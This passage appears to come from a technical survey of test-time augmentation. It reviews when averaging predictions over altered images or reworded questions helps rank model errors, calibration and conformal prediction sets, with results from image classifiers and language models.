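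The softmax baselines in FD-Shifts include the mean over dropout samples as well as raw confidence. One of the benchmark's strongest baselines is an average, so the benchmark doesn't show that averaging is useless. But none of its scores averages over altered images. In recent work, Kalita and Singh tested mean confidence over altered images on ordinary errors, and Wei and colleagues tested it on photographs of screens and prints. Larger benchmarks don't seem to include it.

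FD-Shifts also found a rounding problem that could make averaging look better than it is, because it lowers the score of raw confidence. With the usual 32-bit numbers, a confidence very close to 1 is rounded to exactly 1. This happened for 82% of CIFAR-10 images with the vision transformer, and raw confidence cannot rank these tied answers. Its AUROC was about 0.86 with 32-bit numbers and 0.949 with 64-bit numbers. On the ImageNet photographs, switching to 64-bit numbers raised it from 0.889 to 0.944.

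Averaging over views would break many of these ties, because some views of an image will have a confidence slightly below 1. A study that uses 32-bit numbers could then report a large gain from averaging, even though a single run would have given the same gain if the raw confidence had been calculated more precisely. The benchmark's advice is to convert the logits to 64-bit numbers before applying softmax, or to divide them by a temperature first. The problem is worst for accurate, very confident networks, so it matters more in tests of current models than it did in the 2020 experiments on older networks.

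## Transformations that damage the predictions

Perturbed inputs can help rank a model's errors only if the model still recognizes the right answer in most of those inputs. Several studies have tested this by taking answers from the averaged predictions and measuring the change in accuracy. Their results identify perturbations that reduce accuracy and some ways to limit the damage. But they are only indirect evidence about ranking, because the studies did not hold the model's answers fixed.

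### Answers that averaging corrects and breaks

Shanmugam and colleagues counted how many wrong answers averaging corrects and how many right ones it makes wrong. They made 30 views of each image by cropping the image and its mirror image at the center and the four corners, at three scales (the original size, 4% larger and 10% larger). A second set of 128 views added changes such as blur, shearing and contrast. They ran four networks on ImageNet and on Flowers-102, which contains photographs of 102 kinds of flower.

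For ResNet-18, the ImageNet network mentioned earlier, over a third of the changed labels became wrong, but averaging over the 30 views still raised accuracy from 69.4% to 71.0%. If that fraction excludes changes from one wrong label to another, averaging corrected about 3.5% of all answers and made nearly 2% wrong.

The newest count comes from *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (Chen, Foit and colleagues, 2026), which used microscope images of tissue. These images have no right way up, so quarter-turns and mirror images give eight equally valid views of each one. Across 15 pretrained networks and four datasets, averaging over the views corrected 1.6 answers for each one it made wrong, and accuracy rose in 50 of the 60 combinations. On the hardest dataset, the ratio was about 2 to 1 for the weakest networks and 1.3 to 1 for the strongest. The mistakes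 that strong networks still make are apparently harder to fix by rotating or mirroring the image.

### Why crops break answers

On ImageNet, Shanmugam and colleagues trace much of the damage to crops, which give more weight to small or off-center objects. For one photograph, averaging changed the correct answer, "palace", to "dome". Photographs of guacamole on a plate, or of a lamp with its shade, have the same problem. Averaging can make such an answer right or wrong, depending on which object ImageNet uses as the label. Crops can also single out one of two separate objects, such as a piano and a trombone.

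Enlarging an image can also remove a clue to its class. Leatherback turtles differ from terrapins partly in size, and an Egyptian cat looks like a tabby if most of the picture is fur.

Among the flowers, averaging helped most with roses and least with bougainvilleas. Rose petals have a distinctive texture that remains visible in most crops, but cropping can easily remove a bougainvillea's white stamen. ResNet-50 was equally accurate on primulas and sword lilies, but averaging improved results only for primulas, whose photographs are more alike in texture, scale and color.

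Crops that miss the stamen also lower the averaged confidence in a correct "bougainvillea", which can hurt the ranking even if no answer changes.

### Large losses on small medical images

In *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, Daniel Medeiros found much worse damage. He trained four models on each of three sets of medical images, all 28 pixels wide, and averaged their outputs over 50 randomly altered copies of each test image. The alterations were flips, rotations of up to 15 degrees, mild crops, blur, and changes in brightness and contrast. The original image was not among the views. The table gives accuracy in percent, before and after averaging:

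| Model | Colon tissue | Skin lesions | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 51.3 → 46.0 | 67.3 → 66.9 | 74.7 → 67.1 |
| Two-layer network | 50.4 → 49.9 | 68.4 → 68.4 | 79.5 → 70.7 |
| Small convolutional network | 88.1 → 59.6 | 75.7 → 73.2 | 94.5 → 79.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 87.0 → 55.4 | 74.2 → 75.8 | 95.7 → 85.7 |

Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 cases, although three of the falls were 0.6 points or less. The largest fall was 31.6 points, for ResNet-18 on colon tissue.

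For the convolutional networks, the damage shrank as the number of views increased, although the abstract describes it as growing. ResNet-18 lost as much as 43 points on colon tissue when a single altered view replaced the original, and averaging 50 views recovered about 11 of them. That part of the loss behaves like noise. The rest persisted at 100 views, and noise can't explain it. In the noise formula, going from 50 to 100 views removes at most 1% of the noise variance of a single view, so by then nearly all the noise that averaging can remove is gone. The remaining loss is due to bias, meaning that the alterations push the network's outputs in a consistent direction.

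Medeiros attributes the damage mainly to batch normalization, a common component of image networks that rescales each internal feature to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the training images. After training, the network keeps using its stored mean and variance. Suppose a feature has a stored mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and blurring lowers its mean to 3. The rescaled feature then averages −1 instead of 0. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) explains that all later layers depend on correct rescaling. Every blurred view shifts the feature the same way, so averaging the views does not remove the error.

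Batch normalization probably accounts for some of the loss, but not all of it. Logistic regression and the two-layer network don't use it and still lost 7.7 and 8.8 points on blood cells, while ResNet-18 does use it and gained 1.6 points on skin lesions. The convolutional networks also had more accuracy to lose, and Medeiros didn't train the same network with and without batch normalization, which would have tested the explanation directly.

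The result may not carry over to most uses of averaging. The networks trained only on unaltered images, so rotated and blurred copies were new to them. The low resolution also matters, because rotating an image by 15 degrees mixes the colors of neighboring pixels, and one pixel is 3.6% of the width of these images but only 0.4% of the width of a typical 224-pixel input.

Chen and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on the collection of colon tissue images from which Medeiros's set derives, and averaging raised its accuracy by 1.1 points. Their images were larger than Medeiros's, and their network had been pretrained on ImageNet. Their eight views included the original image, and they used quarter-turns and flips, which rearrange pixels without mixing them. We can't tell from two studies which of these differences matters most. But both studies used ResNet-18, which has batch normalization, so batch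 normalization alone doesn't make averaging harmful.

### A rewording that removes the evidence

An alteration can leave the correct label unchanged and still make it impossible to find. In *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to guess writers' native languages from their English essays. They used 450 essays, covering nine native languages, and had another model correct or rewrite them.

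| Version of the essay | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.9% | 92.4% |
| Minimal corrections by a person | 85.1% | 86.9% |
| Free grammar correction by a language model | 64.9% | 73.5% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 28.7% | 56.4% |

Paraphrasing a text doesn't change its writer's native language, but it removed evidence of that language. The meaning was largely preserved, with a score of 0.847 out of 1 on a standard measure of similarity. One Hindi speaker kept starting sentences with "As we know" and used phrases that may be literal translations. The paraphrase dropped most of these, and the model then guessed Chinese. A newer model, Qwen3.6-Plus, fell from 75.6% to 25.3% with paraphrased text.

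Uluslu and colleagues didn't average over the paraphrases, but doing so would greatly reduce the confidence of most right answers, because the mean probability of the correct language fell from 86% on the originals to 25% on the paraphrases. GPT-4o also tended to default to "Spanish" when it was unsure, so "Spanish" answers would keep more confidence than others whether they were right or wrong. Averaging over more paraphrases can't correct this bias towards one class.

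Whether a paraphrase is a suitable view depends on the question. Paraphrasing an essay would probably do little harm if the model were asked what the essay is about.

### Learned weights

The plain average gives harmful alterations as much weight as useful ones. Shanmugam and colleagues instead used labelled images to learn a weight for each alteration, or for each pair of alteration and class. They chose nonnegative weights that maximized the probability of the correct labels.

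With 30 views, learned weights improved accuracy over the plain average most on the flowers. There MobileNetV2, a small network, had an accuracy of 90.3% on the original images, 90.5% with the plain average and 92.6% with learned weights. On ImageNet, the two kinds of average were within about 0.3 points of each other. The learned weights for ImageNet excluded all views enlarged by 10%, which fits the finding that enlarging favors small objects.

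Averaging can lower accuracy even when the weights are learned. On CIFAR-100 with 128 views, the plain average lowered accuracy from 74.4% to 73.4%, and the average with learned weights lowered it to 73.2%.

Weights can also improve calibration. Le, Paschali and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation*, altered CT scans in six ways, such as rotation, noise and motion blur, each at three strengths. They compared several averages by expected calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and how often the model is right:

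| Method | Blood clots in the lungs | Bleeding in the skull |
|---|---|---|
| Original scan only | 0.239 | 0.051 |
| Plain average | 0.161 | 0.058 |
| One weight per alteration | 0.159 | 0.043 |
| V-ATTA | 0.129 | 0.030 |
| DualTTA | 0.109 | 0.029 |

*Approaching Test Time Augmentation in the Context of Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) introduces V-ATTA, which blends the model's prediction for the original input with a weighted average of its predictions for the altered views. V-ATTA reduces the altered views' share whenever the blend would change the answer. Le and colleagues introduce DualTTA, which uses a similar blend but lets the answer change if the model is clearly more confident on the altered views.

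V-ATTA keeps the predictions fixed, as a fair test of ranking requires, but with two classes its limit on the blend produces ties. Every answer that the blend would have overturned gets a confidence of exactly 0.5, so these answers all tie at the bottom of the list. Plain averaged confidence could fall below 0.5 and keep them in order.

### Choosing views for each input

Kim, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Learning Loss for Test-Time Augmentation*, choose transformations separately for each image. They trained a small second network to predict which of 12 options would give the classifier the lowest loss on that image. The options include rotating, zooming, sharpening and leaving the image alone. The classifier then processes only the one or two versions with the lowest predicted loss.

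This helped on corrupted images but hardly at all on clean ones. For a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-100, using the two best options lowered the error rate from 36.2% to 33.0% on corrupted images and from 23.3% to 23.2% on clean ones. Picking one of the 12 options at random raised the clean error rate to 28.6%.

The second network had trained on the same kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. On four other kinds, using the single best option lowered the error rate from 33.2% to 30.8%. But the network's predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the true losses on ImageNet test images.

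Chen and colleagues make extra views of an image only if the prediction on the original has high entropy, meaning that the probability is spread over several classes. On the hardest dataset, networks specialized in tissue images achieved about 85% of the full gain in accuracy with extra views for 21% of the images.

Entropy predicted well which answers averaging would change, with an AUROC of 0.925. But among the changed answers, no measurement made on the original image separated corrections from new errors much better than chance (the AUROC was about 0.56).

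Saving computation in this way works better for improving accuracy than for ranking errors. Extra views are unlikely to change an answer with a raw confidence of 0.97, so there is little point in generating them if only the answer matters. For ranking, though, the extra views are meant to expose wrong answers with confidence that high, and this method never generates those views.

### Keeping the original view

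In a follow-up experiment, Medeiros added the original image to the average. With one altered view, this cut the small convolutional network's loss on colon tissue from 37.0 points to 8.6, and ResNet-18's loss on blood cells from 21.1 to 2.6. The benefit faded with ten or more altered views, where the original has at most one-eleventh of the weight instead of half.

Giving the original input a fixed share of the weight would prevent this. In *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?*, Bai, Shu and colleagues (2026) always give the original half the weight and divide the other half among altered copies made by an image generator. They average the network's internal representations instead of its probabilities. In a task with five classes and one labelled example of each, three generated copies raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.9%. They don't report results for other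 weights, so the gain can't be credited to the half share.

They also derive when adding one altered view helps in a two-class problem. Their measure counts the average as a quarter of an error when the two views disagree. If the altered view's error rate is higher than the original's by $g$, and the two views disagree on a share $d$ of the images, the average error changes by

$$\frac{g}{2} - \frac{d}{4}$$

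Averaging therefore helps only if $d$ is more than twice $g$. An altered view that is 3 points less accurate than the original must disagree with it on more than 6% of images, and one that is 37 points less accurate must disagree on more than 74%. With the small network's error rates of 12% and 49%, disagreement that high would be impossible in a two-class problem. Two views would then disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, which can happen on at most 12% + 49% = 61% of images.

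### Re-estimating the normalization statistics

If stored means and variances cause the damage, one can measure them again on the altered images without labels. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* does this for corrupted test images, and mixes the new values with the stored ones so that a small batch doesn't give erratic results.

Medeiros tried re-estimation with ten altered views plus the original. On blood cells, ResNet-18 lost 1.3 points with re-estimation and 7.2 without it. This is the best evidence that batch normalization causes part of the damage. But on colon tissue, re-estimation made accuracy worse. Medeiros suggests that the altered tissue images were too different from the training images for the new statistics to be reliable.

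### Averaging before conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of one, and guarantees that the set contains the correct label with a chosen frequency, such as 99%. The method adds an image's classes to the set, from most to least probable, until their total probability reaches a threshold. It sets this threshold using labelled images. The guarantee holds if new images are like the labelled ones, but the sets may be too large to be useful.

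In *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction*, Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues (2025) average the model's predictions over altered copies of each image before building the prediction sets. They learn one weight per alteration from a fifth of the labelled images and set the threshold with the rest, because using the same images for both could break the coverage guarantee.

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a 99% guarantee, the average prediction set shrank from 37.8 labels to 31.2 with 12 alterations and learned weights. The plain average over the same alterations gave 35.6. With only a slight crop and a mirror image, the two methods did about equally well, with 31.7 labels for the plain average and 32.7 for learned weights. Learning the weights therefore seems to matter most when some of the alterations may damage the predictions. The sets still contained the correct label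 as often as guaranteed.

Averaging corrected the top answer for only 3% of the images whose sets shrank. More often, the correct class moved up among the unlikely ones, for example from 200th to 100th place, so fewer wrong classes ranked above it.

### What these results imply about ranking errors

Averaged confidence can rank errors well even when the transformations reduce accuracy. On house numbers, the same views cut accuracy by 13 points but greatly improved the ranking of the original answers.

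The changes in answers do put some limits on the ranking. Suppose we score each answer only by whether averaging would change it, and trust the unchanged ones more. If a share $w$ of the wrong answers and a share $r$ of the right ones would change, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{w - r}{2}$$

For the small convolutional network on colon tissue, accuracy fell from 88.1% to 59.6%, so at least 32% of its right answers changed. We don't know how many of its wrong answers changed to other wrong answers. The AUROC of this simple score could therefore be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.84, so the ranking could be decent even with such a large drop in accuracy.

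Gains in accuracy are no more conclusive. By the estimate above for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, averaging corrected about 11% of the wrong answers and made about 3% of the right ones wrong. Answers that changed were therefore more likely to have been wrong than those that didn't. But most wrong answers stayed the same, and accuracy doesn't measure how their confidence changed. The answers that changed probably already had low raw confidence, as in the tissue images, so raw confidence might have flagged them just as well.

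Better calibration is also weak evidence of better error ranking. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) found that several training methods that improve calibration, including Mixup and label smoothing, made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. These methods lower confidence in all answers, including easy right ones, whose scores then overlap with those of the errors. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) found similar harm on ImageNet. The 2023 paper also notes that calibration and ranking can improve together, so good calibration isn't evidence of poor ranking.

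The area under the curve reported in the radiology study measures how well the model's probabilities separate sick patients from healthy ones, not how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For lung clots, it was 0.651 on the original scans and 0.635 with one learned weight per alteration. Suppose two sick patients get probabilities of disease of 0.60 and 0.45, and a healthy one gets 0.20. The model wrongly calls the second patient healthy with a confidence of 0.55, which is lower than its confidence in either right answer. If averaging changes only the 0.45, to 0.30, both sick patients still rank above the healthy one, so the area under the curve for disease stays at 1. But the confidence in the wrong answer rises to 0.70, above the 0.60 for the first patient, and the AUROC for errors drops from 1 to 0.5.

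Smaller conformal sets show that averaging improved the order of the classes within an image, but error ranking compares confidence across images. If the model labels a photograph of a wolf "fox" and averaging moves "wolf" from 200th to 100th place among the classes, the set may shrink while the confidence in "fox" stays at 0.70.

A large loss of accuracy on single altered views is still a useful warning, because it means that many right answers lose most of their confidence there. Unless wrong answers lose even more, the gap between the two may shrink past the break-even point. Someone with labelled images can check this by keeping the original answers and comparing the AUROC with and without the suspect views. They could also use the same images to fit weights that improve the AUROC, since weights fitted for accuracy or calibration may discard a view that predicts poorly but helps expose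 errors.

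## Rephrased questions put to language models

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, so averaged confidence works for text much as it does for images. The views are rephrasings of the question. The averaged confidence is the mean probability, over all the versions, of the option the model chose for the original wording.

*SPUQ* (2024), an early method of this kind, gives an example of what rewording can expose. Asked whether Jay-Z will turn 60 before Kendrick Lamar, a model answers "No" with a likelihood of 92%, although Jay-Z is much older. Its answers to reworded versions are unstable, so averaging would probably lower the confidence in "No". (An error that the model repeats in every wording would keep its confidence.)

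### Making views of a question

Reordering the options also gives new versions of a multiple-choice question. The probabilities must then be matched by option rather than by letter. If "saliva" is B in one version and D in another, the average combines the probability of B in the first with that of D in the second.

Suppose a model favors the letter A, and gives "saliva" a confidence of 0.7 when it is option A and 0.4 anywhere else. The average over four orders that put each option in each position once is 0.475, wherever "saliva" was originally. Rewording the question can't remove this bias, because each option keeps its letter. None of the studies below reorders the options, so how much reordering would help in practice is an open question.

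Some companies don't reveal their models' probabilities, in which case one can use the vote share, the fraction of versions of the question on which the model gives the original answer. If the answers are free text, one also has to decide which ones mean the same thing. When the probabilities are available, one can place the original answer after each reworded question and read off the probability the model assigns to it, so the same answer is scored each time.

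### An early test with ten rewordings

*Just rephrase it!* (Yang, Chen and Pitas, 2024) tested vote share on three small open models from 2023: Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. It used multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA.

Each model rewrote the questions itself, without seeing the answer options, in one of four styles. "Reword" swaps words for synonyms, "rephrase" also changes the sentence structure, "paraphrase" rebuilds the question, and "expansion" adds detail or context. The model then answered ten versions of each question, always giving its most probable answer. The most common answer became the prediction, and its share of the ten answers became the confidence.

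Yang and colleagues mainly compare this with a baseline that gives every answer a confidence of 100%. Because all the answers tie, the baseline's AUROC is 0.5 for any model on any questions, so beating it is weak evidence for the method.

They also report a more useful comparison, with the probability the model gives its own answer to the original question. For each model and dataset, they use the rewording style with the best, or nearly the best, Brier score. In each cell below, the first number is for the original question and the second for rewordings:

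| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Brier score | AUROC | AUROC from lost answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.742 → 0.602 | 0.503 → 0.509 | 0.741 → 0.847 | 0.832 |
| Llama-2-7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.483 → 0.373 | 0.853 → 0.778 | 0.621 → 0.687 | 0.688 |
| Llama-2-13B, ARC-Challenge | 0.508 → 0.445 | 0.704 → 0.714 | 0.669 → 0.721 | 0.707 |
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Easy | 0.866 → 0.753 | 0.264 → 0.297 | 0.818 → 0.931 | 0.901 |
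| Llama-2-7B, ARC-Easy | 0.672 → 0.535 | 0.493 → 0.603 | 0.779 → 0.830 | 0.844 |
| Llama-2-13B, ARC-Easy | 0.617 → 0.524 | 0.498 → 0.552 | 0.763 → 0.893 | 0.809 |
| Mistral-7B, OpenBookQA | 0.655 → 0.552 | 0.602 → 0.592 | 0.705 → 0.796 | 0.773 |
| Llama-2-7B, OpenBookQA | 0.478 → 0.362 | 0.758 → 0.775 | 0.642 → 0.678 | 0.707 |
| Llama-2-13B, OpenBookQA | 0.418 → 0.428 | 0.723 → 0.729 | 0.650 → 0.730 | – |

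(The last column is a calculation explained below and doesn't come from the paper.)

AUROC rose in all nine cases, and the expected calibration error fell in eight. However, accuracy fell in eight cases, and the Brier score improved in only two. The Brier score here sums the squared errors over the options, so it runs from 0 to 2. For Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge, the expected calibration error fell from 0.252 to 0.133, but the Brier score barely changed because the better calibration roughly made up for the lost accuracy.

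### Why the AUROC gain is not a better ranking of the same answers

On ARC-Challenge, at least 14% of Mistral-7B's answers went from right to wrong. If different rewordings of these questions led the model to different answers, the winning answer had a small vote share, which makes the new errors easy to flag. The AUROC can then rise even if the vote share is no better at finding the original errors.

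We can estimate how large this effect might be. Let $e$ be the original error rate, $e'$ the new one and $A$ the original AUROC. Suppose that no wrong answer became right, that the lost answers were typical of right answers, and that they all fell to the bottom of the ranking. Every remaining right answer then beats every new error, and still beats an old error with probability $A$, so

$$A' = \frac{eA + (e' - e)}{e'}$$

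For Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge, this calculation gives 0.832, most of the way from 0.741 to the reported 0.847. The last column of the table shows the results for the other cases. In seven of the eight cases, the calculation gives more than 70% of the reported gain, and in three of those it gives the whole gain or more.

In practice, not all new errors would rank at the bottom, so this calculation overstates the effect somewhat. The Llama-2-13B results are harder to explain this way. Its AUROC on OpenBookQA rose by 0.08 while its accuracy rose slightly, and on ARC-Easy the calculation accounts for only about a third of the gain. But some answers probably changed there too, so even these two results don't show that the method ranks a fixed set of answers better. Yang and colleagues could have measured that directly by scoring each original answer by its share of the ten votes, but they don't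 report it.

The rewordings themselves probably caused much of the lost accuracy. In one question about which part of the digestive system first changes food chemically, the right option is saliva in the mouth. Mistral-7B expanded the question to specify an organ or region that does this "through enzyme secretion", which is closer to the wording of the two wrong options that begin with "Enzymes". Such a rewording steers the model towards a wrong answer, whereas paraphrasing the essays discussed earlier removed evidence for the right one.

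Yang and colleagues also suspect that some rewordings destroy the question's meaning. As they added more of them, AUROC and calibration kept improving but accuracy fell, and the Brier score was best with about five rewordings.

### When the vote share equals the hidden probability

Yang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to trust the vote share. Take a question with two possible answers, A and B, and let $u$ be the margin, the logit of A minus the logit of B, for an average wording. With two answers, softmax gives

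$$p(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

Suppose each rewording adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the margin. The model answers A whenever $u + \epsilon$ is positive. If $F(z)$ is the probability that the noise is below $z$, and the noise is symmetric around zero, then the vote share of A over many rewordings approaches

$$P(\epsilon > -u) = 1 - F(-u) = F(u)$$

The standard logistic distribution is bell-shaped, and its cumulative distribution function, $F(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$, is the softmax formula for two answers. So if rewording adds standard logistic noise, the vote share equals the hidden probability. At a margin of 2, both are 0.88.

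The noise is useful here, while in the earlier theory it was something to average away. Without it, the model would answer A every time, and a user who sees only the answers couldn't tell a margin of 2 from a margin of 20.

If the noise has scale $s$ and center $\mu$ instead of 1 and 0, the vote share becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u + \mu)/s}}$$

| Noise | Vote share at margin 2 | Vote share at margin 0.5 |
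|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Half as wide | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Twice as wide | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Standard width, centered on −1 | 0.73 | 0.38 |

The model looks more confident than its hidden probability when the noise is narrow, and less confident when the noise is wide. This is equivalent to dividing the logits by a temperature of $s$. With two answers, the ranking stays the same if $s$ is the same for every question, but it can change if $s$ varies. For example, a margin of 2 with wide noise ($s = 2$) and a margin of 0.5 with narrow noise ($s = 0.5$) both give a confidence of 0.73.

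Off-center noise means the rewordings favor one answer. In the last row, they favor B strongly enough that B wins the vote at a margin of 0.5. This bias can hurt the ranking, as in the earlier example of the blur that favors "cat".

(Yang and colleagues approximate the vote share by $0.5 + (p - 0.5)/s$. This is fairly close for wide noise, giving 0.69 instead of 0.73 at a margin of 2 with $s = 2$. For narrow noise it can exceed 1.)

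The proof covers only the case of two possible answers, but Yang and colleagues expect it to be informative when two options are much more probable than the rest. They tested Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge with 100 rewordings of each question in the expansion style, and found that the noise roughly followed a logistic distribution.

The proposition doesn't predict a better ranking. If it held exactly and the original wording were an average one, the vote share over unlimited rewordings would rank answers just as raw confidence does. With ten rewordings, the ranking would be worse, because the typical sampling error is about 0.10 when the true vote share is 0.88. Any real improvement would have to come from something else, such as original wordings that happen to favor a wrong answer.

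### Rewording or asking the same question again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so asking the same question repeatedly can also produce several answers. When the answer is a single letter, this mostly recovers the model's raw confidence. An answer with a probability of 0.9 comes up about nine times in ten, and two answers with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 will nearly always tie. Repeated samples can be more informative if the model writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning may differ each time.

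Yang and colleagues also tried repeated sampling on the same models. For Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge, accuracy stayed at about 0.74, but the AUROC was 0.60, well below the 0.741 from the model's own probabilities, probably because the model was so confident that most of its answers tied in score. For Llama-2-13B, the better of two sampling methods reached AUROCs of 0.766, 0.866 and 0.733 on the three datasets, about as good as the 0.721, 0.893 and 0.730 from the rewordings in the table.

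Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, compared the two approaches with the same total number of answers. They used 1,000 general-knowledge questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and ranked answers by a disagreement score. The score places each answer as a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together, and measures how far the points spread. Cox and colleagues call their results calibration, but they measure AUROC:

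| Model and dataset | 12 answers to one wording | 2 answers to each of 6 wordings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 0.692 | 0.720 |
| Llama-2-7B chat, TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Llama-2-7B chat, Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 |
| Llama-2-7B base, TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama-2-7B base, Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 |

On TriviaQA, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with one answer to each of six wordings (0.849) than with twelve answers to a single wording. So a new wording helped more than another answer to the same wording, as one would expect if answers to the same wording share more of their noise.

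Cox and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each sampling method, so they didn't hold the answers fixed. But rewording didn't lower GPT-3.5's accuracy, so its gain is unlikely to have come from new errors that were easy to detect. Each method also uses the same number of answers, although writing the rewordings takes extra work.

Rephrasing hardly helped the base model, which was trained only to predict text. The chat version was also trained on human feedback. Cox and colleagues split the spread of the answers into a part between wordings and a part within them. With six answers to each of two wordings, about 17% of the spread would fall between wordings if a model ignored wording. On TriviaQA the figure was 34% for the base model and 38% for the chat model. The base model was therefore sensitive to wording too, but this sensitivity did little to identify its wrong answers.

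Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini and two sizes of Qwen3 on 500 questions from each of three datasets. Each model answered the original question once at low randomness, and every sampling-based method scored that same answer. The methods based on repeated sampling used five answers to the original question, while *SPUQ* used five versions of the question, including the original.

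The benchmark's form of *SPUQ* doesn't use probabilities. It averages the similarity in meaning between the original answer and each answer to a rewording, and gives more weight to rewordings that are closer to the original question. These are its AUROCs, averaged over the four models, beside two methods based on repeated sampling:

| Dataset | Five wordings (*SPUQ*) | One wording, similarity between answers | One wording, contradictions with the answer |
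|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.803 | 0.766 | 0.782 |
| HotpotQA | 0.796 | 0.773 | 0.803 |
| CoQA | 0.728 | 0.757 | 0.763 |
| Average | 0.776 | 0.765 | 0.783 |

The similarity method is the closer comparison because it also measures how alike the answers are, though it compares all pairs of answers. Rewording did better than the similarity method on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but worse on CoQA, whose questions come from the middle of conversations and may be harder to reword safely. The method in the last column, which uses a separate model to look for contradictions, had the highest average of all the sampling methods tested. How the answers are compared therefore matters about as much as whether the question is reworded.

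Wang and Zhang also averaged the confidence that models state in words. Repeating the simplest prompt five times without changing it raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.81. The answers could change in this test, but average accuracy rose by less than a point, so the gain is unlikely to come from extra errors. Averaging can therefore help without any rewording, but it requires five times as many calls.

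### Averages over several prompts

Some recent work averages probabilities over prompts, but each probability is for the answer the model gave to that prompt. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) describes a baseline of this kind, called prompt ensembles, for models that answer questions about images. The model answers the original question and $N$ rewordings, and the confidence is the average likelihood of these $N + 1$ responses, adjusted for length. Like the mean of each view's highest probability, this average can stay high when the responses conflict. Averaging the likelihood of the original answer under every prompt would reveal the conflict using the same number of prompts.

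*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) applies prompt ensembles to models that control robots. The robot acts only on the original instruction, so the 20 rewordings provide extra confidence estimates at the start of the task without changing the outcome. A rewording produced exactly the same complete action as the original instruction in only 10% to 43% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The study concerns calibration and doesn't establish whether averaging ranks failures better.

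Confidence from a single rephrased prompt is an unreliable substitute for an average over several. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a paraphrased prompt raised the AUROC of one model's stated confidence from 0.920 to 0.944 but lowered another's from 0.959 to 0.927, though each model made fewer than ten errors.

### Paraphrase-aware conformal prediction

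Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) average each option's probability over six rewordings of the question and build conformal prediction sets from the averages (*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*). They tested the method on seven multiple-choice benchmarks with six options per question, mainly using the model Qwen3-8B.

The full method uses probabilities from a small classifier, the proxy, instead of the model's own. The proxy learns from labelled questions to predict the right option from the model's internal representation of the question. The method averages the proxy's probabilities over the rewordings, leaving out the original question.

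A further experiment separates the effect of the proxy from that of averaging. The researchers set the threshold on original questions and then tested on reworded ones, aiming for sets that contain the right answer 90% of the time. These are averages over five benchmarks and three runs:

| Source of probabilities | Versions | Accuracy | Sets with the right answer | Options per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
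| Model | 1 | 65.7% | 91.4% | 2.89 |
| Model | 6 | 65.5% | 86.1% | 2.04 |
| Proxy | 1 | 80.4% | 90.0% | 1.36 |
| Proxy | 6 | 80.3% | 89.8% | 1.33 |

Most of the improvement comes from the proxy. Averaging its probabilities shrinks the sets by only 2%, but it also makes them more stable. Rewording a question changed an average of 0.17 options per set, compared with 0.20 without averaging.

Averaging the model's own probabilities gave smaller sets, but they missed the 90% target. The threshold came from rewordings of original questions, while the test used rewordings of already reworded questions. The guarantee carries over only if both produce the same distribution of wordings, which they apparently didn't here.

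When both the threshold and the test used original questions, the averaged probabilities came close to the target. But averaging produced larger sets than a single version did on four of the five benchmarks. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the sets had 2.48 options, compared with 2.17 for a single version. These results aren't encouraging, and they are the most direct recent evidence on averaging a model's own probabilities over rewordings.

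The figure of 2.89 options for a single version is probably too high because of rounding. On a benchmark of dialogue responses, scoring each option by one minus its probability gave sets averaging 5.72 of the six options. Scoring by the negative logarithm of the probability, which should put the options in the same order, gave 3.36. Subtracting a very small probability from one probably gives a result that rounds to one, which leaves many options tied, much as rounding does with very high confidences in image classifiers.

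Xin and colleagues measure sets of options and don't report AUROC. The proxy also changes many answers, so their results don't show whether averaging ranks a fixed set of answers better.

The method is slow for a gain this small. On one graphics processor, the full method took about 1.6 seconds per question, compared with about 0.02 seconds for one run on the original question. Processing 16 questions at a time reduced the slowdown from as much as 83 times to between 23 and 37 times. Writing the rewordings took 67% to 97% of the time, because the model has to generate whole sentences but needs only one pass to score the options. With MMLU questions in batches of 16, two rewordings took about half as long as six. In a separate test on MMLU, two rewordings gave sets of nearly the same size as six did, 1.92 options compared with 1.88.

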